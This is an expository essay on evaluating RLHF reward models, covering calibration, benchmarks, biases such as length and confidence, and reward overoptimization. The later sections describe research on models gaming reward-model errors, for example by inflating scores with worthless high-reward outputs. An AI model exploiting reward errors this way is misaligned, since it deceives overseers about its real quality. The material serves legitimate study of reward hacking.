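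*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. It proves that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, a flexible enough Bradley-Terry model orders responses by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives. In effect, the model replaces each annotator's opinion of a response with the share of alternatives that the annotator likes less, so a response that an annotator finds disastrous counts the same as one they merely like least.

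Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. A reward model trained on everyone's choices gives lower scores to responses that mention the grants. This slightly improves the chatbot for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

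Disagreement doesn't always cause this problem. If people's deviations from the mean utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions the fitted scores rank responses by mean utility. The problem arises when some responses divide people more than others do. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order can then be wrong even if, in every pair, a majority favours the response with the higher mean utility. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of mean utilities from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

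They showed the effect in reward models trained on Anthropic's data, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested each reward model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful response, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
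|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

An average reward from the third reward model mixes the two aims in proportions that nobody chose deliberately.

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree or that their choices reflect different aims. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation for helpfulness data and 77% for harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. Another version scored the harmful response higher on 32.1% of jailbreaks when the researchers used its mean score, and on 13.4% when they used a score from the bottom of the distribution. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with either score. An evaluator could use the same distributions to find prompts where an average reward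 combines sharply opposed opinions.

### Cycles

Disagreement can also produce preferences that go round in a circle. The following scores are invented, and each row favours a different option.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A leads B by 2 in two rows and trails by 4 in the other, so its win rate against B is (0.881 + 0.881 + 0.018)/3 = 59%. By the same arithmetic, B beats C and C beats A, each 59% of the time.

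If the rows are prompts and the columns are language models, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly on every prompt, yet the win rates over the task form a cycle even though all three models have the same average reward. The reward model itself is still accurate, since a company can compute the correct 59% win rate for any pair by applying σ to the reward gap on each prompt and averaging the results.

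If the rows are three equal groups of annotators and the columns are responses to one prompt, the reward model has only one score for each response, and the best fit makes all three scores equal. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, and no later calculation can recover the 59% from those scores.

Fang and colleagues describe the general restriction, strong stochastic transitivity. If people prefer i to j at least half the time, and j to k at least half the time, then they must prefer i to k at least as often as in either of those comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model imposes this rule, and replacing its logistic function with another curve, such as the normal one in Thurstone-Mosteller, doesn't remove it. The alternatives are to estimate each pair's win probability separately, under weaker assumptions, or to rank by a count of wins, such as the Borda count.

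Cycles seem to matter little on leaderboards. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) compared plain Bradley-Terry with more flexible models, one of which allows cycles, using 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models. The flexible models improved the prediction of held-out votes by at most 0.02% and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs of language models absent from the training data. But this comparison tested for cycles among language models, with votes pooled across all prompts. Cycles among responses to a single prompt could still be common, and data that compare each response only once can't reveal them.

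### When the scale of the gaps is wrong

A weakness of the predicted win rate is that multiplying every score by the same positive number can change which language model has the higher rate. This multiplication never changes which model has the higher average reward.

| Scores multiplied by | A's lead in average reward | Predicted win rate for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 50.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 44.7% |
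| 2 | 0.50 | 33.9% |

As the scores grow, A's lead in average reward rises and its predicted win rate falls towards 25%, the share of prompts on which it has the higher score. Halving the scores gives A a narrow lead on both measures. Training length and the strength of any penalty on large scores affect the scale of the scores, so the accuracy of a predicted win rate depends on the reward model's calibration.

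The scale may also differ from prompt to prompt. Let q(x, y) be the quality of a response and k(x) a number that is larger when annotators choose more consistently. The log-odds that people prefer A on prompt x are then

k(x) · [q(x, y_A) − q(x, y_B)].

Choices between two responses to a prompt depend only on the product of their difference in quality and the care with which it is judged. A reward gap of 2 could therefore mean a large difference judged carelessly or a small one judged with great care.

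Suppose A is better at lookups by as much as B is better at joins, and the task contains equal numbers of each. Annotators can check a lookup at a glance, so they prefer A's lookups 88% of the time, a reward gap of 2. They find joins harder to judge and prefer B's only 73% of the time, a gap of 1. A therefore leads by 0.5 in average reward and has a win rate of 57%, although the two are equally good overall. The win rate correctly predicts what these annotators would choose, but if the company cares whether the query works, both measures give too much weight to lookups.

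Subtracting a reference score doesn't help, because it changes the zero on each prompt but not the size of the gaps. Dividing each prompt's gaps by their typical size wouldn't solve the problem either, because large gaps can come from consistent annotators or from real differences in quality, and dividing would shrink both kinds.

### Near-copies on Chatbot Arena

Scale can also vary between pairs of language models. Two versions of one language model tend to write similar responses, so a voter comparing them can focus on the few differences. Choice theorists have long expected people to choose between such similar options more consistently than a single score for each would imply.

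Bakshi and colleagues tested this by multiplying the score gap by a number k that depends on how closely the two language models are related. They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for the others, after dropping ties and then any pair with fewer than 50 votes left.

| Relationship | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one language model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Different sizes, same generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
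| Same developer, different generation | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

In votes between versions, the log-odds of winning are 1.37 times what the Bradley-Terry model predicts. A predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents imply 60.3%.

The figure for versions depends on the treatment of ties, which are more common between related models. It falls to 1.21 in a statistical model that gives all ties their own probability, and to 1.19 if each tie counts as half a win. A newer set of votes on other language models gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17 for the three relationships. That set is much smaller, and it is better evidence for a general effect than for any one figure.

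The researchers offer correlated noise as a possible explanation. If a voter's random likes and dislikes apply equally to both responses, they cancel in the comparison, which leaves less noise, so the better response wins more often. Under this explanation, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between versions, assuming no correlation between unrelated language models. In the newer votes, comparisons between similarly worded responses were also more decisive. The researchers can't rule out that different voters want different things, or that mixing many prompts together produces part of the effect.

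The correction hardly changes the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated language models. No two closely related models swap places. The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. In simulations based on the fitted scores, about 260 direct votes between the two versions gave the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Estimating it from votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points from the scoring rule alone, no matter how many votes were used.

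Reward models are often trained on pairs of responses from one language model to the same prompt, which are about as close to copies as two responses get. If the Arena effect carries over to reward models, one that uses a single scale for all pairs would underestimate the gaps between such responses. Bakshi and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis. Part of the Arena effect may come from pooling many prompts, which a reward model doesn't do.

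They looked for the effect in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries. Pairs from the same language model gave a multiplier of 1.17, with an interval of 1.08 to 1.24. But the training portion of the data alone gave only 1.02, and pairs of more similar summaries were less decisive, the opposite of the Arena pattern. They consider the test inconclusive.

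## Checking the reward model against people on the task

Predicting a win rate of 44.7% for A assumes that the reward model's scores reflect which of two SQL queries people would choose. The model was trained on other people's choices on other prompts, so the company should have people judge some of A's and B's responses, then compare their choices with the scores.

### How to run the check

1. Draw a random sample of the task's prompts and take one response from each language model.
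2. Show people both responses in random order, without names, and ask which is better. For SQL, the judges should be analysts who can run the queries. Have a second analyst judge some of the pairs too, to find out how often people agree with each other.
3. Score the same responses with the reward model.
4. Compare the scores with the choices in three ways: by pairwise accuracy, by calibration, and by which language model comes out ahead.

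Pairwise accuracy is the share of choices in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts equal scores as half a correct prediction. A perfect reward model won't reach 100%, because people don't always choose the response most people prefer. If the predicted probabilities in the SQL example were exactly right, the reward model's accuracy would be (98.2% + 3 × 73.1%)/4 = 79%. An accuracy of 70% would be fairly good in that case, but poor on a task where people nearly always agree.

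A single score isn't a probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, so calibration applies to the predicted probabilities σ(gap). The usual method sorts the predictions into bins, such as 60% to 70%, and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often people made the predicted choice. The expected calibration error is the average absolute difference, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

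A low calibration error doesn't make a reward model useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that a constant prediction equal to the overall average has zero calibration error. It therefore helps to also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0). Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and better predictions lower it.

Subtracting A's average predicted win rate from its observed win rate shows whether the reward model favours one of the candidates. A negative result means the reward model overrates A.

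### How an accurate reward model can pick the wrong language model

Suppose people compare A's and B's responses to 1,000 prompts and prefer A's on 450 and B's on 550. Two reward models score the same responses. For simplicity, each reward model's scores for A and B differ by the same absolute amount on every prompt.

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in A's favour | 100 | 150 |
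| Errors in B's favour | 0 | 150 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Prompts on which A scores higher | 550 | 450 |
| Size of each gap | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| A's lead in average reward | 0.22 | −0.085 |
| Predicted win rate for A | 54% | 48% |

Reward model 1 is far more accurate than reward model 2, but it ranks the wrong language model higher because all its errors favour A. The errors of reward model 2 cancel out. The number of prompts on which A scores higher equals the number on which people prefer A, plus the errors in A's favour, minus the errors in B's favour. With 90% accuracy, A's share of the prompts can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points. Accuracy alone guarantees the right order here only if it is above 95%.

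Reward model 1 can also pass a calibration test. A gap of 2.20 means a predicted probability of 90%, and its predictions are right 90% of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026) computes calibration after adding a flipped copy of every comparison. This makes sense for a general test, where the order of the responses is arbitrary, but it mixes errors in A's favour with errors in B's favour, so reward model 1 gets a calibration error of zero.

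The company should therefore always compute the probability that people prefer A. On the 550 prompts where reward model 1 predicts a 90% chance that people prefer A, they choose A 82% of the time. On the other 450, it predicts a 10% chance, and people never choose A. Overall, it predicts a win rate of 54% and the observed rate is 45%, so it overrates A by 9 percentage points.

### Meta's check of Llama 2

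*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta checked its reward models against human ratings while developing the chatbot Llama 2-Chat. Three annotators rated responses on a seven-point scale, and the researchers plotted the average reward score against the rating, separately for helpfulness and safety. They found the reward models "well calibrated" overall and concluded that a single response's score was a useful measure, even though the models were trained on comparisons between pairs of responses.

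Calibration has a looser meaning here, roughly that responses with higher ratings also get higher scores. The plot doesn't test predicted probabilities, and it can't show whether the reward models treated Llama 2-Chat and its competitors equally.

The researchers were aware of the second problem. They used the reward models to choose among versions of Llama 2-Chat, but had people evaluate the major ones. They also scored responses with a second reward model, trained on public data, and saw no divergence. When they used their own reward models to compare Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT, they warned that the result might favour Llama 2-Chat and repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 2-Chat's lead shrank, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. When people compared the largest version with ChatGPT, it won 36% of the time and tied 31.5%, or about 52% if a tie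 counts as half a win. The prompts were different, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the automatic judges were biased, but the difference is in the direction the researchers had warned about.

"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" reports pairwise accuracy by how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response. The helpfulness reward model's accuracy was 80.7% when annotators rated the response significantly better, 67.5% for better, 60.9% for slightly better and 54.7% when they saw little or no difference. As Llama 2-Chat improved, more and more pairs fell into the last group. A reward model's accuracy can therefore drop just because the responses have become more alike, and its accuracy on responses from one set of language models is a poor guide to its accuracy on responses from another.

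### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Few companies collect their own human choices, so most people pick a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested what such scores predict. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts:

- 16,038 human choices from Chatbot Arena between the responses of 20 language models.
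- 2,555 prompts with answers that a program or an answer key can check, and 32 responses to each prompt from a single language model.

They then used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 responses. They paired the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen other one and trained the copy using direct preference optimization, which trains a language model directly on such pairs. They put the copies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

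The copies' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained original. Four of the nine reward models produced copies that scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. Pairwise accuracy on the human choices was the best predictor of the copies' Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers used each reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average accuracy. Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with the Arena scores. All these correlations are uncertain because they come from only nine reward models and one training method.

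*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) later trained language models with 13 reward models and found that plain accuracy was a worse predictor than versions of accuracy that account for how harmful an error is. The paper still describes reliable evaluation of reward models as an open problem.

These experiments test which reward model is best for training. For comparing language models, a more relevant measure is how well a reward model's ranking of the 20 language models matches the human ranking. This rank correlation had almost no relationship with the training results, so a benchmark that helps choose a reward model for one purpose can be misleading for the other.

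In the same data, too, higher accuracy on individual choices didn't always mean a better ranking of language models. The reward model Athene-RM-70B agreed with only 66.6% of human choices, but its ranking of the 20 language models had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking. Starling-RM-34B had an accuracy of 62.9% and a rank correlation of 0.81. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model acting as judge, was slightly less accurate than Starling, at 62.6%, but had a rank correlation of 0.94. The 20 language models differed a lot in quality, though, which makes them easier to rank than two close candidates. The rankings also came from pairwise wins, so they don't test the average reward directly.

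### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unpublished requests that people had sent to chatbots. In five of its six categories, the reward model must score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25%. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On these, a good reward model puts a larger gap between right and wrong answers than between the right answers themselves.

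In one study, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses on seven other tests, including mathematics and programming. A reward model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with how good its picks were. Benchmark scores were much more weakly linked to results in reinforcement learning. In 17 training runs, reward models with scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good language models, provided they had started from the same language model as the one in training and had learned from the same set of prompts. The results were a lot worse when either was different.

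A reward model can score well overall and still do poorly in one category. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 75.8 overall, with 94.2% on safety, 70.5% on mathematics and 40.3% on following precise instructions. For a company that needs queries in a fixed format, the 40.3% matters more than the overall score.

Calibration also depends on the category. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) converted reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 into probabilities that each of the four responses was the correct one. Well-calibrated reward models tended to be accurate too, but this correlation was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that a small error in these categories can make a response completely wrong, so a reward model's confidence is a weaker sign of whether the response is right. The same is probably true of SQL.

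### Looking for prompts where reward models disagree

A fixed benchmark may contain few prompts that separate two good reward models. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search for such prompts. They rewrote 1,000 prompts from existing tests and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. They scored all the responses with ten reward models and rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, they picked the ten pairs of responses where the two models differed most on the gap between the responses' scores. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged these 450 cases.

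Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with the judge 91.6% of the time and came first. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%, although *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

The 24.9% comes from cases where two reward models preferred different responses, so it doesn't show that this reward model is usually wrong. In each case one of the two had to disagree with the judge, and the ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%. The cases were also deliberately extreme, and the judge was a language model rather than a person. The winning reward model had learned partly from another language model's choices, which may have helped it agree with the judge.

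It's unclear from the benchmarks whether Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B is a good reward model. It came first in this competition and scored well on RewardBench 2, but the language model that Frick and colleagues trained with it did no better than the original. The company could still borrow the competition's idea by scoring A's and B's queries with two reward models and having analysts look at the biggest disagreements. This would find errors quickly, but the company would need a random sample to estimate accuracy or a win rate on the task.

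### Where the errors come from

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models and found that they systematically reward or penalise responses for resembling the style of particular language models. This error is among the worst for comparing A and B, because a reward model that gives higher scores to A's style can inflate the reward of nearly every response A writes.

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and generated a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 and a padded correct one of about 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older reward model preferred the short correct answer to the wrong one no more often than chance, but usually preferred the padded one. Several newer models erred in the other direction and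 sometimes preferred the short wrong answer to the padded correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long responses and seem to have overcorrected. An evaluator therefore can't assume that length bias favours the wordier language model.

**Confidence and agreement.** When the same researchers began correct answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and they still favoured responses that agree with the user. If an analyst wrongly believes that a column holds net prices, a response that points this out could score lower than one that just writes the query.

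On the checkable prompts in Preference Proxy Evaluations, the reward model InternLM2-7B-Reward preferred the correct answer to a wrong one 73% of the time in mathematics but only 44% of the time in programming, which is worse than chance. Annotators may be able to judge whether an explanation is clear but not whether the program works. A reward model can also make the correct choice for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that when reward models wrote a critique before choosing, 20% to 30% of their correct choices came with a flawed critique. A Bradley-Terry reward model outputs only a score, so there is no critique to inspect.

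The company's own check can miss errors of this last kind. If the analysts only read the queries, they may miss the same dropped customers that earlier annotators missed, and the reward model's scores will appear accurate when compared with their judgments. Running each query on a test database gives better evidence.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Trying to correct a known bias by subtracting something from the score, such as a penalty for each word, can go wrong, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each penalty.

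| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty made responses shorter, as intended, but it also made the language model more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a test with only those questions would not have shown the drop. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Reward models already give higher scores to confident responses, so cutting hedges raises the reward both by making the response shorter and by making it sound more confident.

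Length can also be linked to flattery. The researchers collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that sided with the post's author were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the language model and the post, so a length penalty would favour them.

The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. The proof constructs four starting language models and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test data the same for all of them. Every benchmark therefore gives the same result in all four cases, even one based on the true quality of each response. But training with the corrected reward model improves one language model without side effects, improves another while strengthening a different bias,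 and makes the other two worse. The outcome depends on the responses the trained language model writes, which a fixed test set doesn't contain.

The researchers reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such side effects. True quality fell in at least one setting for five of the methods, and for two of these the fall appeared only when the researchers retested them. One retested method removes the correlation between length and reward across a whole set of responses. On one test it cut the average size of this correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now gave higher rewards to shorter responses, and for three of them the correlation between length and reward was stronger than before.

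The theorem is about training, where the language model adapts to the reward model (the subject of the next section). A company that only compares A and B has an easier problem, because both sets of responses already exist. It can apply the correction and check whether the scores of those responses match human choices better. This check is still needed if the developer reports that the correction worked on a benchmark.

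### Overall agreement and agreement within a prompt

Evaluators often summarise a check with one correlation between scores and human ratings over all prompts and responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with quality scores already stored in the dataset. The same statistical problem arises with Bradley-Terry reward models and fresh human choices, though the study used neither.

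The overall correlation was 0.47, but among responses to the same prompt it was only 0.27. When the judge chose among the four responses, it achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick. It chose the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the stored scores. A judge can correlate fairly well with the stored scores by giving low scores on prompts that usually get poor responses, even if it can't distinguish better responses from worse ones to the same prompt. Such a judge may help with selection across prompts, as in *Poolwise*, but not with choosing between two responses to the same prompt.

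Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two similar responses tied 67% of the time. When Landesberg instead asked it which of two responses was better, ties fell from 60% to 4% on a separate set of pairs, and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21% to 61%. A Bradley-Terry reward model avoids this particular weakness because it rarely produces exact ties.

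The result also depends on which responses are included. Adding deliberately bad ones raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart. A check on A and B should therefore use their actual responses, without adding obviously bad ones.

Landesberg says that overall agreement can be the right measure for comparing whole language models, but warns that a biased judge can still distort the ranking. With only two candidates, the warning seems more important than the first point. Comparing A and B on the same prompts cancels out the prompt-level agreement that produced most of the 0.47. Adding 0.3 to all of A's scores would barely change the overall correlation if scores vary widely, but it could easily put A ahead.

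### What to require on a new task

Before trusting an average reward on a new task, a reader should ask for the following:

- **Human choices between these language models on this task.** They should come from a random sample of prompts. Benchmark scores are useful for deciding which reward models to try.
- **Judges who can recognise a good response.** The report should say how often two judges agree, because an accuracy of 66% means little without that figure. Where a program can check the result, as with SQL, it should.
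- **The predicted and observed win rates, with a margin of error for the difference.** If the probabilities in the SQL example are right, 200 human choices determine the difference to within about 5.4 percentage points. A's predicted win rate is 5.3 points below 50%, so even 200 choices are barely enough to rule out a bias that would reverse the order.
- **The same difference for parts of the sample.** The obvious splits are by type of prompt, by which response is longer and by which one hedges. If the reward model overrates A only when A's response is longer, the company knows what is wrong.
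- **A new check when a candidate changes.** A new version of A, or just a new system prompt, can change its style and length, and with them the reward model's errors.

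## Scoring a language model that was trained against the reward model

Suppose the company checks the reward model and finds that its errors favour neither A nor B. A's developer then releases a new version trained to get high scores from that reward model, and A's average reward jumps. Part of the jump comes from better queries. The rest comes from the reward model's mistakes, because any process that favours high-scoring responses also favours responses whose scores are too high. Scoring more prompts doesn't help, since the mistakes now tend to raise A's score on every prompt.

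### How keeping the best response inflates its score

The effect is easiest to see in best-of-n selection, where a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This reward model is reasonably accurate, ranking two random responses in the correct order of quality 75% of the time.

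The scores have a standard deviation of √2 = 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the kept response scores 2.50 on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so each accounts for half of the 2.50.

| Responses per prompt | Average score of the kept response | Its average quality | Its average error |
|---|---|---|---|
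| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

If nobody selects responses with the reward model, its errors cancel and the average reward equals the average quality. If B's unselected responses have an average quality of 1.50, their average reward is also 1.50. With best-of-16 selection, A has an average reward of 2.50, a full point higher than B's, although the average quality of its responses is 0.25 lower.

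*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal errors. The share of the gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the variance of the scores. Halving the standard deviation of the error would raise that share from 50% to 80%. Prompt offsets do not affect this share.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting language model

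Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but it changes the language model itself. With the penalty written out, the objective that Liu and colleagues give is

E_x [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} r(x, y) − γ · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x)) ],

where x runs over the training prompts and, as before, π₀ is the starting language model and γ the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the mean of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses y from π. It is 0 if the two language models are identical, and 4.6 if the trained one always gives a response that the starting one gives 1% of the time. Best-of-n selection also moves away from the starting language model, by at most log n − (n − 1)/n according to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025). That is 1.8 for n = 16.

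Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty in 2026. It limits how far errors can accumulate, but it doesn't remove them from the score. The best solution weights each response by exp(r(x, y)/γ). In the small case above, with γ = 1, this raises the average reward by 2, of which 1 is quality and 1 is error, and halving γ doubles both amounts.

Overrating one response by a point multiplies its odds against the others by e^(1/γ), which is 2.7 for γ = 1 and about 22,000 for γ = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the quality lost to reward errors, which includes this exponential factor. Only the ratio of the score to the penalty, r/γ, matters, so doubling all the scores by training the reward model for longer has the same effect as halving the penalty.

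Whether quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens depends on how common extreme errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that quality keeps rising if it is light-tailed and has no upper limit, and if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Light-tailed means that very large values are exponentially rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a language model can earn a very high average reward while staying close to the model it started from and performing no better than it.

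Suppose the starting language model writes some worthless string once in a million responses, and the reward model gives the string a score of 1,000. A language model that writes it 1% of the time gains 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.08, less than half the 0.19 for picking the better of two responses, so the KL penalty is very small.

Kwa and colleagues found no sign of such extremes when the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 responses by Llama 2-Chat. They also searched for high-scoring strings of tokens. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward at a KL divergence of 13. These results are reassuring about this reward model, but light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them, and the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

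### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Measuring true quality throughout many training runs would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked its gold score as a proxy for true quality.

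The smaller reward models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One of the prompts was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses, according to a small reward model, was "A sponge", with a score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 but had a gold score of −0.34. (Single prompts are erratic. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was higher than the sponge's.)

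Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed a simple curve for each method. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting language model's gold score set to 0, the curves are

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, which peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β);
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) with a height of β·e^(α/β − 1).

The constants α and β differ between the methods and between reward models. The following values are invented.

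| | Best-of-n, α = 1, β = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, α = 1, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 (n ≈ 1,400) | 20 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence where the gain is gone | 25 | 148 |

At a KL divergence of 148, the language model from this reinforcement learning run is no better than the one the run started from, but its average reward would probably be close to the highest so far in the run.

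The researchers found the formulas by trial. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is good evidence for the formula. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Independent, normally distributed errors in the reward model would make quality rise more slowly than the score, but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer responses may be better within the training data but not beyond a certain length.

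Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the overoptimization. Using a language model of 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal overoptimization under the two methods.

The penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence from the starting language model, it left the gold score unchanged but raised the score from the reward model used in training. The penalty therefore made the average reward a worse guide to quality there in these runs. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

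### Newer work on the curves

The constants α and β change with the amount of human data, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the largest possible gain in quality. If the KL divergence is at most K and the reward model learned from M comparisons, the gain is at most

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

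where σ is the standard deviation of quality across responses and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K limits how strongly the language model can favour good responses. The M limits how many responses anyone has information about: M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M normal draws is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean.

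They tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of up to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. A straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks with noise-free labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted about equally well. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

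More data therefore helps slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. Ten times as many comparisons justify increasing the KL divergence by about 2.3, and increasing it further mostly adds error. However, these experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and involved no human judges or reinforcement learning.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues revise the other part of the curve, the initial rise in proportion to d. They prove that the best solution to the penalized objective raises the average reward by exactly

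γ · [KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π)].

This equals a constant times d if rewards are normally distributed, but not in general. In the paper's experiments on safety and summarization, best-of-n came close to the highest average reward possible at each KL divergence, while three common training methods fell well short. The formula describes the reward that the language model trains on, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain is a real improvement on the task.

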